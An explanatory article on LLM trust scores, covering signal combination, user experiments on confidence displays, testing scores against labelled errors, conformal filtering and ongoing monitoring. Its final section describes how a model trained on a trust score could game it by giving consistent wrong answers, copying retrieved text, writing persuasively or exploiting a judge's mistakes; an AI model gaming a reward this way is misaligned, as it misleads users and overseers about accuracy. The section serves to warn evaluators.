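The learned weights did worst on both measures, possibly because the regression learned only whether an estimate reached an accuracy of 0.4 and so couldn't distinguish a fairly good estimate from an excellent one. Adding more signals didn't help much, since a combination of three had the lowest area under the curve, at 0.513.

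The overall figures also don't show how much the extra signals helped to reject repeated errors. Across 20 models, agreement alone rejected only 1.3% of the estimates that were wrong every time, while the eight signals with hand-set weights rejected 40.9%. But in a matched comparison, the share of correct estimates kept fell from 98.6% to 72.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful repeated errors are in the application.

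### One number or several ratings

A system could avoid much of this information loss by showing the signals separately. *Beyond Confidence Scores* argues for separate ratings of source credibility, support for claims and compliance with policies, because different failures need different responses. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) adds that the same uncertainty score can mean different things depending on whether the retrieved passage contains enough evidence. A separate rating for the evidence would help users interpret the uncertainty score.

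Rug, Böhmer and Pfattheicher (2025), in *From Logic to Language*, define a trust index as a list of ratings from the start. They give the example of two draft emails telling employees about a possible merger:

| Draft | Clarity | Reassurance | Professionalism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but alarming | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Vague but reassuring | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The average favours the alarming draft. Rug and colleagues count a draft as good enough only if every rating reaches its own minimum. With a minimum of 0.4 for each, the alarming draft fails and the vague one passes. They propose setting each minimum at the lowest value of that rating among drafts that human evaluators approved, so one lenient approval could lower the standard for all later drafts. The proposal is theoretical and illustrated only by a toy program.

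A program must eventually show the answer or withhold it, and a person with 500 answers to review needs to know which to check first. A list of ratings for each answer doesn't put the answers in order unless someone decides how to trade one rating against another, which again requires weights.

Using a separate minimum for each signal produces a yes-or-no decision without weights, but each minimum adds a chance of rejecting a good answer. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 10% of good answers, together they reject about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Setting each minimum also requires labelled examples.

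The two approaches can work together. Yu and colleagues' acceptance rule requires a minimum total score and also sets separate limits on three of the signals, so a high total can't make up for a very poor value on any of those three. For the Tampere index, a similar rule could reject any answer with a P above a fixed limit, whatever its T. The system could then use P to decide whether to remove a document, and search again if F is low.

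## Showing the score to users: an experiment with 5,151 people

A program can compare a trust score with a threshold, but a person has to decide what the number means and whether to act on it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how people in the US make these decisions. In 2025 they interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151.

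### How people read a percentage

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. One design showed confidence as a percentage, either 85% or 30%. The interviewees understood the percentage in different ways:

- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is correct
- how closely the answer matches its source

One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said "I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between interpretations of confidence during their interviews.

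These readings can give very different numbers. Suppose a chatbot gives five tips for looking after a plant, all copied from one web page, and one of them is wrong. Then 80% of the answer is correct and 100% of it matches the source, but the chance that the whole answer is correct is zero. If a chatbot shows a groundedness score without explaining it, some users will take it for the chance that the answer is right.

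Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. In the survey, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

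### The screenshot experiment

Each of the 5,151 people in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Below the answer, the screenshot showed one of the following:

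- a label saying "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with a sentence in the answer expressing confidence or doubt
- nothing

People rated the answer and the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again. The table covers everyone who saw some expression of confidence.

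| | High confidence shown | Low confidence shown | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy before the reveal | 3.77 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| Change in trust after the reveal | −0.57 | −0.41 | +0.45 | −1.42 |

Showing high confidence instead of low raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points. Correct answers were rated higher than incorrect ones by about the same amount. Both effects are small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 0.9. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, using people's own judgment as a trust score would give an AUROC of only about 0.55.

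The type of display made little difference. Before the reveal, labels and source icons produced the most trust and percentages produced the least, even though the interviewees had preferred percentages, but these differences were only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The comparison also favours source icons, because they had no "low" version, while some people in the percentage group saw 30%.

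After participants learned whether an answer was correct, the type of display had no detectable effect on their trust, while trust in correct and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations. The lack of a display effect is weak evidence against showing scores, because a score is meant to help users before they know whether an answer is correct.

Trust fell further after high-confidence displays, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. One interviewee said they would be "very mad" about a confident mistake. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge such mistakes especially harshly, so cautious displays may be safer.

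A simpler explanation for most of the difference is that a high-confidence display raises trust at first, so trust falls further once people rely on what they have learned about the answer. The extra fall of 0.15 points is the same size as the initial boost to perceived accuracy. The effect of confidence did depend on whether the answer was correct, but only very slightly.

### Confidence unrelated to correctness

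The experiment shows how much a displayed trust score can influence people, but not whether a good one would help them, or by how much. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer was as likely to be shown with "85%" as a correct one. The displayed confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 by design, and people would have done best to ignore it.

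Each person also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn how often answers marked 85% turn out to be right, as someone who uses a chatbot every day might. They also only gave opinions, and might have paid more attention to the score if they had needed to act on the answer.

### Colouring phrases by score

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the error is. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) scored each part of an answer separately and coloured each part on a scale from red to green. The scores measured agreement with a source text, which the researchers told participants to assume was accurate.

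Two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, compared a plain answer with six marked-up versions of the same text. The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the most popular version, which coloured every phrase.

| | First experiment: plain | First experiment: coloured | Second experiment: plain | Second experiment: coloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system | 2.63 | 3.31 | 2.75 | 3.67 |
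| Ease of judging accuracy | 4.29 | 4.74 | 4.81 | 5.03 |

Trust rose in both experiments. Checking felt easier in the first, but the smaller gain in the second could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the rating for ease of checking fell from 4.81 to 3.57 when users saw more detail, with each separate term having its own number.

Everyone saw the plain version first, so some of the change may come from reading the same text again. Do and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find the errors, so people who felt an answer was easier to check may not catch more mistakes. The scores were also unusually good. In the first experiment the researchers set them by hand, and in the second they compared the answer with a version known to be correct, which a live system wouldn't have.

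### Whether trust should rise

About half of the answer in the first colouring experiment was wrong, so more trust in that answer would be bad. But participants rated their trust in the AI system, and a system that points out its own mistakes may deserve more trust. The ratings don't distinguish trust in the answer from trust in the system.

Do and colleagues argue that the colours helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. In the first experiment, the 17 people who first considered the answer accurate lowered their trust on average, while the other 87 raised theirs. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate second one. Having a group rate the plain answer twice would have shown how much of the change was due to this effect.

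Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, measured both trust and the accuracy of people's judgments. They gave 148 employees of the same company AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants then judged whether a statement about each person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

| Treatment of the biography | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgments | Opened the reference |
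|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Highlighting the false facts didn't raise trust or improve judgments. People who saw the highlights did worse than those who saw the plain text, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. They did reliably worse than people who read the versions with the false facts removed or made vaguer.

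Higher trust was reasonable for those two versions because the text was more accurate, but human annotators had identified the false facts. An automatic detector would miss some errors and remove some true statements, and the resulting text would look equally clean. Readers might then trust the remaining errors more than they would have in the original.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) separately measures two kinds of mistake in cases where a person first disagrees with the AI. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones that the person doesn't switch to. A display that makes people trust every answer more reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so average trust is a poor measure of success.

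Many users may gain little from trusting language models more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study of ChatGPT users in which people's final answers agreed with ChatGPT's in 33 of 34 cases when it was right, and in 9 of 13 cases when it was wrong.

### Learning what a score is worth

People can learn to use a score well if they find out each time whether the answer was correct. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, a simulated AI stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. Each animation had equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

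In the standard version, people accepted 48% of wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 18% in the last ten. Over the same period, the share of correct answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%.

Participants also learned to correct for an overconfident AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Learning was harder when high confidence meant a wrong answer, and 44% of participants in that version were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds.

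The task was much easier than judging real answers. The settings that Li and Steyvers give imply that the AI's confidence had an AUROC above 0.99. This confidence wasn't calibrated even in the standard version, where answers shown with 60% confidence were correct about 96% of the time. People could succeed by accepting answers with confidence above 50% and rejecting those below. So for regular users who get feedback, a score that separates right from wrong answers may be useful even if it is poorly calibrated.

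Chatbot users often don't get that feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser, without any trust scores. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. A person who never learns which answers were wrong may see a score of "85%" hundreds of times without learning how often answers with that score are correct.

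Even a perfectly calibrated score can help some people more than others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a 24-round card game played by 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They could change their guess after seeing the AI's probability that the card was red.

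The AI's probability was equally well calibrated in the three main groups, but the groups differed in how the game chose the 21 visible cards. In one group, the game tended to show too many black cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's probability suggested, and too many red cards in the opposite case. This made the players' own impressions misleading in the cases where they could have improved on the AI's probability. When players in this group started with the worse guess, they were at least 15 percentage points less likely than players in the other two groups to end with the better one.

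Adjusting the AI's probabilities to account for players' own confidence improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The game is artificial, but the difficulty could also arise with a chatbot. A doctor and a patient who see the same score of 0.7 have different knowledge for judging the answer, and a score that is calibrated across all users doesn't necessarily add the right information for each of them.

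### Errors caught and correct answers rejected

Without feedback, a display may simply make people more cautious about every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions from a law school admissions test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some advice had words highlighted where the model had given them a low probability, while other advice ended with a fixed reminder to verify it. The table counts only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

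| Display | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56% | 66% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Fixed reminder | 44% | 71% |

The highlights made people reject more wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, though that change could be due to chance. If it is real, the value of the highlights depends on how often the model is wrong. They stop people from following 18 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice and 14 of every 100 pieces of correct advice, so the benefit outweighs the loss only if more than about 44% of the advice is wrong.

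Half of the advice in the experiment was correct. If 90% had been correct and people had behaved the same way, the share of good decisions would have fallen from about 64% to 53%. The fixed reminder gave a better balance, even though it was the same for every answer and so couldn't show which ones were wrong. It didn't have this benefit in a second task, in which people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

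A score can also lead people to check answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step or colours on individual words. No display reliably made people's final answers more accurate. Colours on words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for reasoning steps led them to search the web and open links less.

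Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of existing methods, so they didn't select answers for the quality of their scores. Their results are therefore better evidence about ordinary scores than about what a very good score could achieve.

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) used a much more accurate detector, which correctly classified 96.5% of sentences as supported by the source documents, contradicted by them or impossible to verify from them. Twelve people each read 80 answers about fictional companies and took a short quiz on each answer, with the documents available for checking.

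| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unverifiable sentences | 88% |
| Separate colours and an explanation | 87% |

Participants ranked the version with explanations most useful, but their results were no better than with separate colours. They opened the documents less often with explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

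In a further test, Kamei and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 10 of 20 new answers. People got 79% of the quiz questions right for the mislabeled answers, compared with 90% for the rest. The two sets had different questions, so part of the gap may be due to one set being harder.

The quiz measured whether people found the right information, not whether they accepted or rejected each sentence. The detector wrongly marked 19 of 501 supported sentences in the main material as doubtful, and the results don't show how often readers dismissed a true statement because of these errors.

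## How to test whether a score tracks actual errors

In the screenshot experiment with 5,151 people, the confidence shown beside an answer was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Before showing a real score to anyone, a developer should check that it does relate to correctness. The basic test is to collect answers with their scores, have people judge whether each answer is correct, and compare the scores with those judgments.

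### Decide what counts as an error

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "Canberra". A model replies that it is Canberra, founded in 1913. The date is right, but it isn't in the reference. A judge will mark the answer wrong if they check whether the reference supports all of it, but right if they look for false statements.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this choice matters. One person labelled 900 answers from three small models, marking an answer wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail. A second person independently labelled 300 of them. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

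GPT-5.4 then judged the same answers. When prompted to judge whether the reference supported the answer, it marked 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B as wrong, while the human marked 153, and its kappa with the human labels was only 0.02. Prompting it to look for contradictions and false claims raised kappa to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of about 0.7 with either prompt, so two strong models can apply the same vague instruction very differently.

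A groundedness score should be tested against whether the supplied text supports the answer. If users will read the score as the chance that an answer is correct, it must be tested against whether the answer is true. Replies that decline or ask for clarification need their own label, because counting them as errors can reverse a result. The judging procedure in *CHORD* (2026) therefore sorts replies into correct, hallucinated and declined before reducing them to two classes.

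### Choose the answers and freeze the score

The answers tested should be a random sample of those the system gives its users. User complaints are a poor substitute, because they include only the errors that someone noticed. Questions written for the test can also be unrepresentative. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (Lee, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a language model wrote from the passages containing the answers. The researchers warn that this favours retrieval, because a search that finds the right passage has also found the answer.

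Before anyone judges the test answers, the developer should fix the model version, the prompts, the weights and the threshold. Otherwise the developer can keep adjusting the score until it happens to fit the test. If a developer tried 20 unrelated, useless scores on 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, the best score would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average by luck.

The developer should also decide in advance what result would count as success. Lee and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer. They tested using this confidence to choose questions for further training and, separately, to decide whether the model should answer from memory, answer from retrieved documents or decline. Both uses failed to meet the criteria that they had recorded before each experiment in a version-control system, which keeps a dated history of changes.

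This record also limited how Lee and colleagues could handle a mistake. In their first analysis, the second use met three of its four criteria, but the code had compared it with a single pooled baseline instead of with each baseline separately. In the corrected analysis, it met two, and they reported both results.

### Hide the score from the judges

Judges should see the answers in random order and without scores. A judge who sees a score of 0.95 may check the answer less carefully, which would make high scores look more accurate than they are. Judges also need a way to look things up. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators first compared each answer with the reference, then consulted other sources if they still couldn't decide.

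At least two people should judge some of the same answers. If they often disagree, the criterion is probably unclear, and small differences between scores mean little.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the test includes 200 answers with scores of about 0.9, and 170 of them are correct. The observed accuracy is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 89%. The scores are probably too high, but the gap could be as small as 1 percentage point or as large as 11.

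To measure a rate of about 90% to within 2 points either way, the developer needs about 864 answers in that score range:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 864

Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 3,457.

These numbers apply separately to each group the developer wants to check. If the 200 answers cover five topics equally, each topic has 40. A topic with 34 correct answers out of 40 also has a rate of 85%, but its interval runs from 71% to 93%.

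Testing a score separately on each topic, language and question type is worthwhile because it can fail completely in one of them. *HALP* (2026) describes a detector for models that answer questions about images. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86 across eight application domains. The lowest value came from the domain with the most errors, where the model was wrong 47% of the time and users most needed a warning.

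The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. In one of Lee and colleagues' collections, about 16 questions came from each document, so a confusing document could affect many answers. They repeated their analysis, resampling whole documents instead of single questions. This didn't change any of their conclusions, but it could elsewhere.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a score flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The usefulness of its warnings depends on how often the model is wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

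| | 2% of answers wrong | 20% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 12 | 120 |
| Correct answers flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 11% | 60% |
| Wrong answers missed | 8 | 80 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 0.9% | 10% |

If 2% of answers contain errors, a reviewer would look through 110 flagged answers to find 12 mistakes. Users who see these warnings may start to ignore them, since about nine in ten are false alarms. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Test results should therefore include the number of true and false alarms at the threshold the system will use.

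Rare errors also make AUROC hard to measure precisely. If a test of 1,000 answers includes only 20 errors, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. With 100 errors, the interval narrows to about 0.75 to 0.85. At an error rate of 2%, finding 100 errors requires judging about 5,000 answers.

Judges can save work by checking all the flagged answers and only a sample of the rest. In the example above, they could check all 110 flagged answers and 200 of the other 890. Each of those 200 then stands for 4.45 answers in the calculations. This measures false alarms well but missed errors poorly. If the judges found two errors among the 200, the best estimate would be nine missed errors in total, but the true number could be about 30.

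### Correct for mistakes by automatic judges

Judging thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so most researchers use a language model. Its mistakes then become part of the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relationship:

judged accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.80. A group of answers that is really 90% correct will then appear 87.5% correct, and a group that is really 30% correct will appear 42.5% correct. A perfectly calibrated score would therefore look too high at the top of its range and too low at the bottom.

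If people label some of the same answers, the developer can estimate the judge's two rates and reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first group, this gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.90. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, along with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of the test and the human-labelled sample.

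The correction works badly with a poor judge. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, Fiedler found that Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the judged accuracy by about 11.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between two models. Correcting both models' results with the same values can then make the better model look worse, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Testing a trust score on two languages or topics carries the same risk if the judge is better at one of them, in which case each language or topic needs its own human-labelled sample.

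### Check whether answer length explains the result

Random mistakes in the labels pull AUROC towards 0.5, which makes a score look worse than it is, but other mistakes make it look better. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that a factor systematically distorts AUROC when it affects both the score and the mistakes in the labels. Their main example is the length of the answer.

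Many studies decide whether an answer is correct by measuring how many words it shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets an F1 score of 1, but "The capital city of France is called Paris" gets 0.22 because seven of its eight words aren't in the reference. With a common cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong.

Some trust scores are also higher for short answers. One such score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.9 and an eight-token answer scores 0.43.

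A small example shows how this can make a useless score look good. Suppose half of 100 answers are short, half are long, and 80% of each group are correct. The score simply rates short answers higher, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The labelling method judges the short answers properly but marks half of the correct long ones as wrong:

| | Marked correct | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers (high score) | 40 | 10 |
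| Long answers (low score) | 20 | 30 |

Counting ties as one half, the AUROC is now

(40 × 30 + 0.5 × (40 × 10 + 20 × 30)) / (60 × 40) = 0.71

If the same 20 mistakes had been spread evenly over short and long answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data, using eight uncertainty measures, four models and four datasets. When they labelled answers by word overlap or embedding similarity, answer length alone did about as well as proper uncertainty measures. When language models judged the answers, length did worst. The model judges agreed best with people on 450 answers, so the results based on their labels are more believable.

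*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a score's AUROC can depend on how answers are labeled correct or incorrect. On Mistral 7B's answers to questions people had typed into Google, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with word-overlap labels but only 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower number. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.) Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

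Lenient labels can cause problems too. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In one dataset, an error in the prompt format made the model keep writing until it reached the length limit, so its typical answer had 45 words. The lenient rule accepted 81% of the answers based on retrieved text, while a word-overlap rule accepted 5%. Across all datasets and models, the confidence score's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 under the lenient rule and from 0.55 to 0.72 under the word-overlap rule.

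A developer can check whether a score is just tracking answer length by calculating AUROC separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that reads a model's internal state. Its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each of four length bands, so length doesn't explain its success. AUROC fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of the answers, but there were only 31 of those.

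Length is the easiest shared factor to spot, but the language model itself can be another. If the same model calculates the trust score and judges the answers, it may make the same mistake in both tasks, giving a wrong answer a high score and then labeling it correct. A different model is a safer judge, but people should still check a sample of its verdicts.

### Compare with simple alternatives

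A trust score that takes ten extra model calls should do better than counting the words in the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* found that rules based on length often matched or beat more complex methods, including semantic entropy. Length may be a legitimate signal, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes, but in that case the developer can measure it directly without the extra model calls.

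A constant score is another useful baseline. If 98% of answers are correct, giving every answer a score of 0.98 produces a Brier score of 0.0196. A trust score with a Brier score of 0.018 is only 8% better than that, even though 0.018 looks excellent by itself.

The comparison should also include the same system running without the score. In Lee and colleagues' second experiment, the system used the score to decide how to answer each question. On a collection of scientific documents, it was right on 72.5% of the questions it answered and would have been right on 51.1% of those it declined, so the score did help identify harder questions. But when the system answered every question from the retrieved documents, it was right 80.6% of the time, so it did better without the score.

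The score could add almost no correct answers. Across two collections, each model answered only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with retrieved text. Lee and colleagues recommend measuring this possible gain before building such a system. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that suited retrieval, so the score might be more useful where searches often fail.

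If a score combines several signals, the developer should also remove them one at a time and repeat the test on the same answers. The developer can then drop any signal that makes no difference. Lee and colleagues did this in their other experiment, which used a combination of signals to choose questions for further training. Removing the model's confidence caused no detectable loss in any of nine runs on three models. For Gemma 2 9B, the version without confidence met both main criteria, while the full version met neither.

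If two signals are nearly identical, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both may make the score much worse. Removing signals one at a time can therefore hide their value. Testing each signal alone as well helps to detect this.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use a score to set a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. One version splits each answer into claims, scores the claims and removes those that score below the threshold. To set the threshold, the developer needs answers whose claims people have already checked. For each of these answers, the method finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims.

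Suppose there are 99 checked answers and the target is 90%. The method sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering. With fewer than nine checked answers, no threshold is high enough to guarantee 90%, so the method removes everything.

This guarantee holds however good or bad the score is, but only on average over questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), the standard method met its target for questions about inventions and landmarks together, but not for each topic. A method could succeed on 98% of questions about inventions and 82% of those about landmarks. The average would be 90%, but users asking about landmarks would get less protection than that.

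*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible with limited data unless one makes strong assumptions. A label such as "90% guaranteed" beside an answer would therefore mislead users who took it as the chance that this answer is correct.

The guarantee also requires the new answers to resemble the checked ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scores based on entailment models were less affected by this mismatch, but filtering with them removed far more correct claims.

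An empty answer contains no false claims, so a method can meet its target by removing nearly everything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore argues for also judging these methods by how much useful content they keep. How much they keep depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable score.

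### Repeat the test as things change

A score that passes a test in March may be wrong by June if the provider updates the model or the facts change. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes a 2026 benchmark that looks for such changes. The charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

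Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to account for a policy change. Several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In one case, a chatbot failed to give a coherent answer.

Repeated sampling won't detect that an answer has gone out of date. If a benefit rises, a model without web access may keep giving the old amount with the same trust score.

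Full Fact's benchmark rates chatbots and doesn't test trust scores. Its 22 questions would also be too few to measure a score's calibration. Asking them daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 1,540 answers would give only as much information as about 43 independent ones. Repeating the questions does help show when an answer changes. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, so others could calculate trust scores for the same answers and see whether the scores change when the answers do.

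Writing new questions each day gives a better measure of current accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week test of six commercial chatbots in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC news in six regional services. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, so it made about 92 errors on 2,100 questions. That is enough for a rough test of a trust score overall, but if the errors were spread evenly, each region would have only about 15.

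A company can monitor its own system by having people judge a random sample of answers every month. Large changes in accuracy can be detected with fewer answers than small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% among high-scoring answers, the company needs about 200 judged answers with high scores from before the change and 200 from after. Detecting a fall to 87% takes about 1,800 from each period. Any known change to the model, the prompts or the document collection is a reason to repeat the full test without waiting for the monthly samples.

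### When a model learns to raise its score

If developers use a trust score as a reward when they train a model, the model can raise its score by being right more often or by learning whatever else the score responds to. Agreement between samples rises if the model always gives the same answer, even a wrong one. Groundedness rises if the model copies sentences from the retrieved text, whether or not they answer the question. Self-check ratings may rise if the model writes more persuasively.

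Automatic measures can be easy to exploit. *The Illusion of Progress* showed that repeating text could change an answer's word-overlap score without changing its factual content. A model trained on such a measure could learn to repeat text to get a better score.

In the worst case, training raises every score and leaves accuracy unchanged. If a model is still right 80% of the time but all its answers now score 0.95, the scores overstate accuracy by 15 percentage points and no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

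Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can cause a milder version of this problem without any training. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10% of wrong answers. If a system writes five wrong answers to a question and shows the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the check's mistakes are independent. A developer who had tested the score only on single answers would expect 10%.

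Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately is safer. With the Brier score as a penalty, a model that has a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states a confidence of 0.7, and 0.30 if it exaggerates and states 1. But a model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0, so the training has to reward correct answers as well.

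This kind of training still depends on error labels, and a model can learn to exploit an automatic judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a trust score. If the developer then tests the score with the same judge, the test will count those mistakes as successes. After any such training, the developer needs to repeat the test with new answers and human judges.
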